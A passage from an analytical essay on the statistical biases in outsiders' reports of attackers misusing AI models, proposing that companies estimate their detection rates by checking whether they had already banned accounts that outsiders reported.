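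Outsiders are also more likely to find long campaigns than short ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 campaigns. The AI company stops 90 of them after one day, and the other 10 run for 50 days. If an outsider's chance of finding a campaign is proportional to its length, about 85% of the campaigns outsiders find will be the 50-day ones. Gambit's cases could therefore look much as they do even if Anthropic stopped most attackers almost at once.

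A bias in the other direction affects recent cases. A report that ends in August can include a campaign that began in July only if someone caught it within a few weeks. Those still undetected will appear in later reports, if at all. Recent campaigns would therefore tend to look shorter even if detection had not improved.

The companies could roughly estimate their detection rates without knowing the total number of attackers. Each time an outsider reports a campaign, a company could check whether it had already banned the accounts involved. If outsiders reported 20 campaigns and the company had already stopped 8 of them, its detection rate for campaigns like those would be about 40%. The estimate would apply mainly to careless attackers and would need more than a handful of cases, but the company could repeat it each year to see whether detection was improving. In the Mexican case, neither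 company appears to have banned the attacker before hearing from Gambit. For Aur0ra, the June ransomware campaign and the OALABS case, the AI companies are not known to have said whether they had banned the accounts involved before outsiders reported them.
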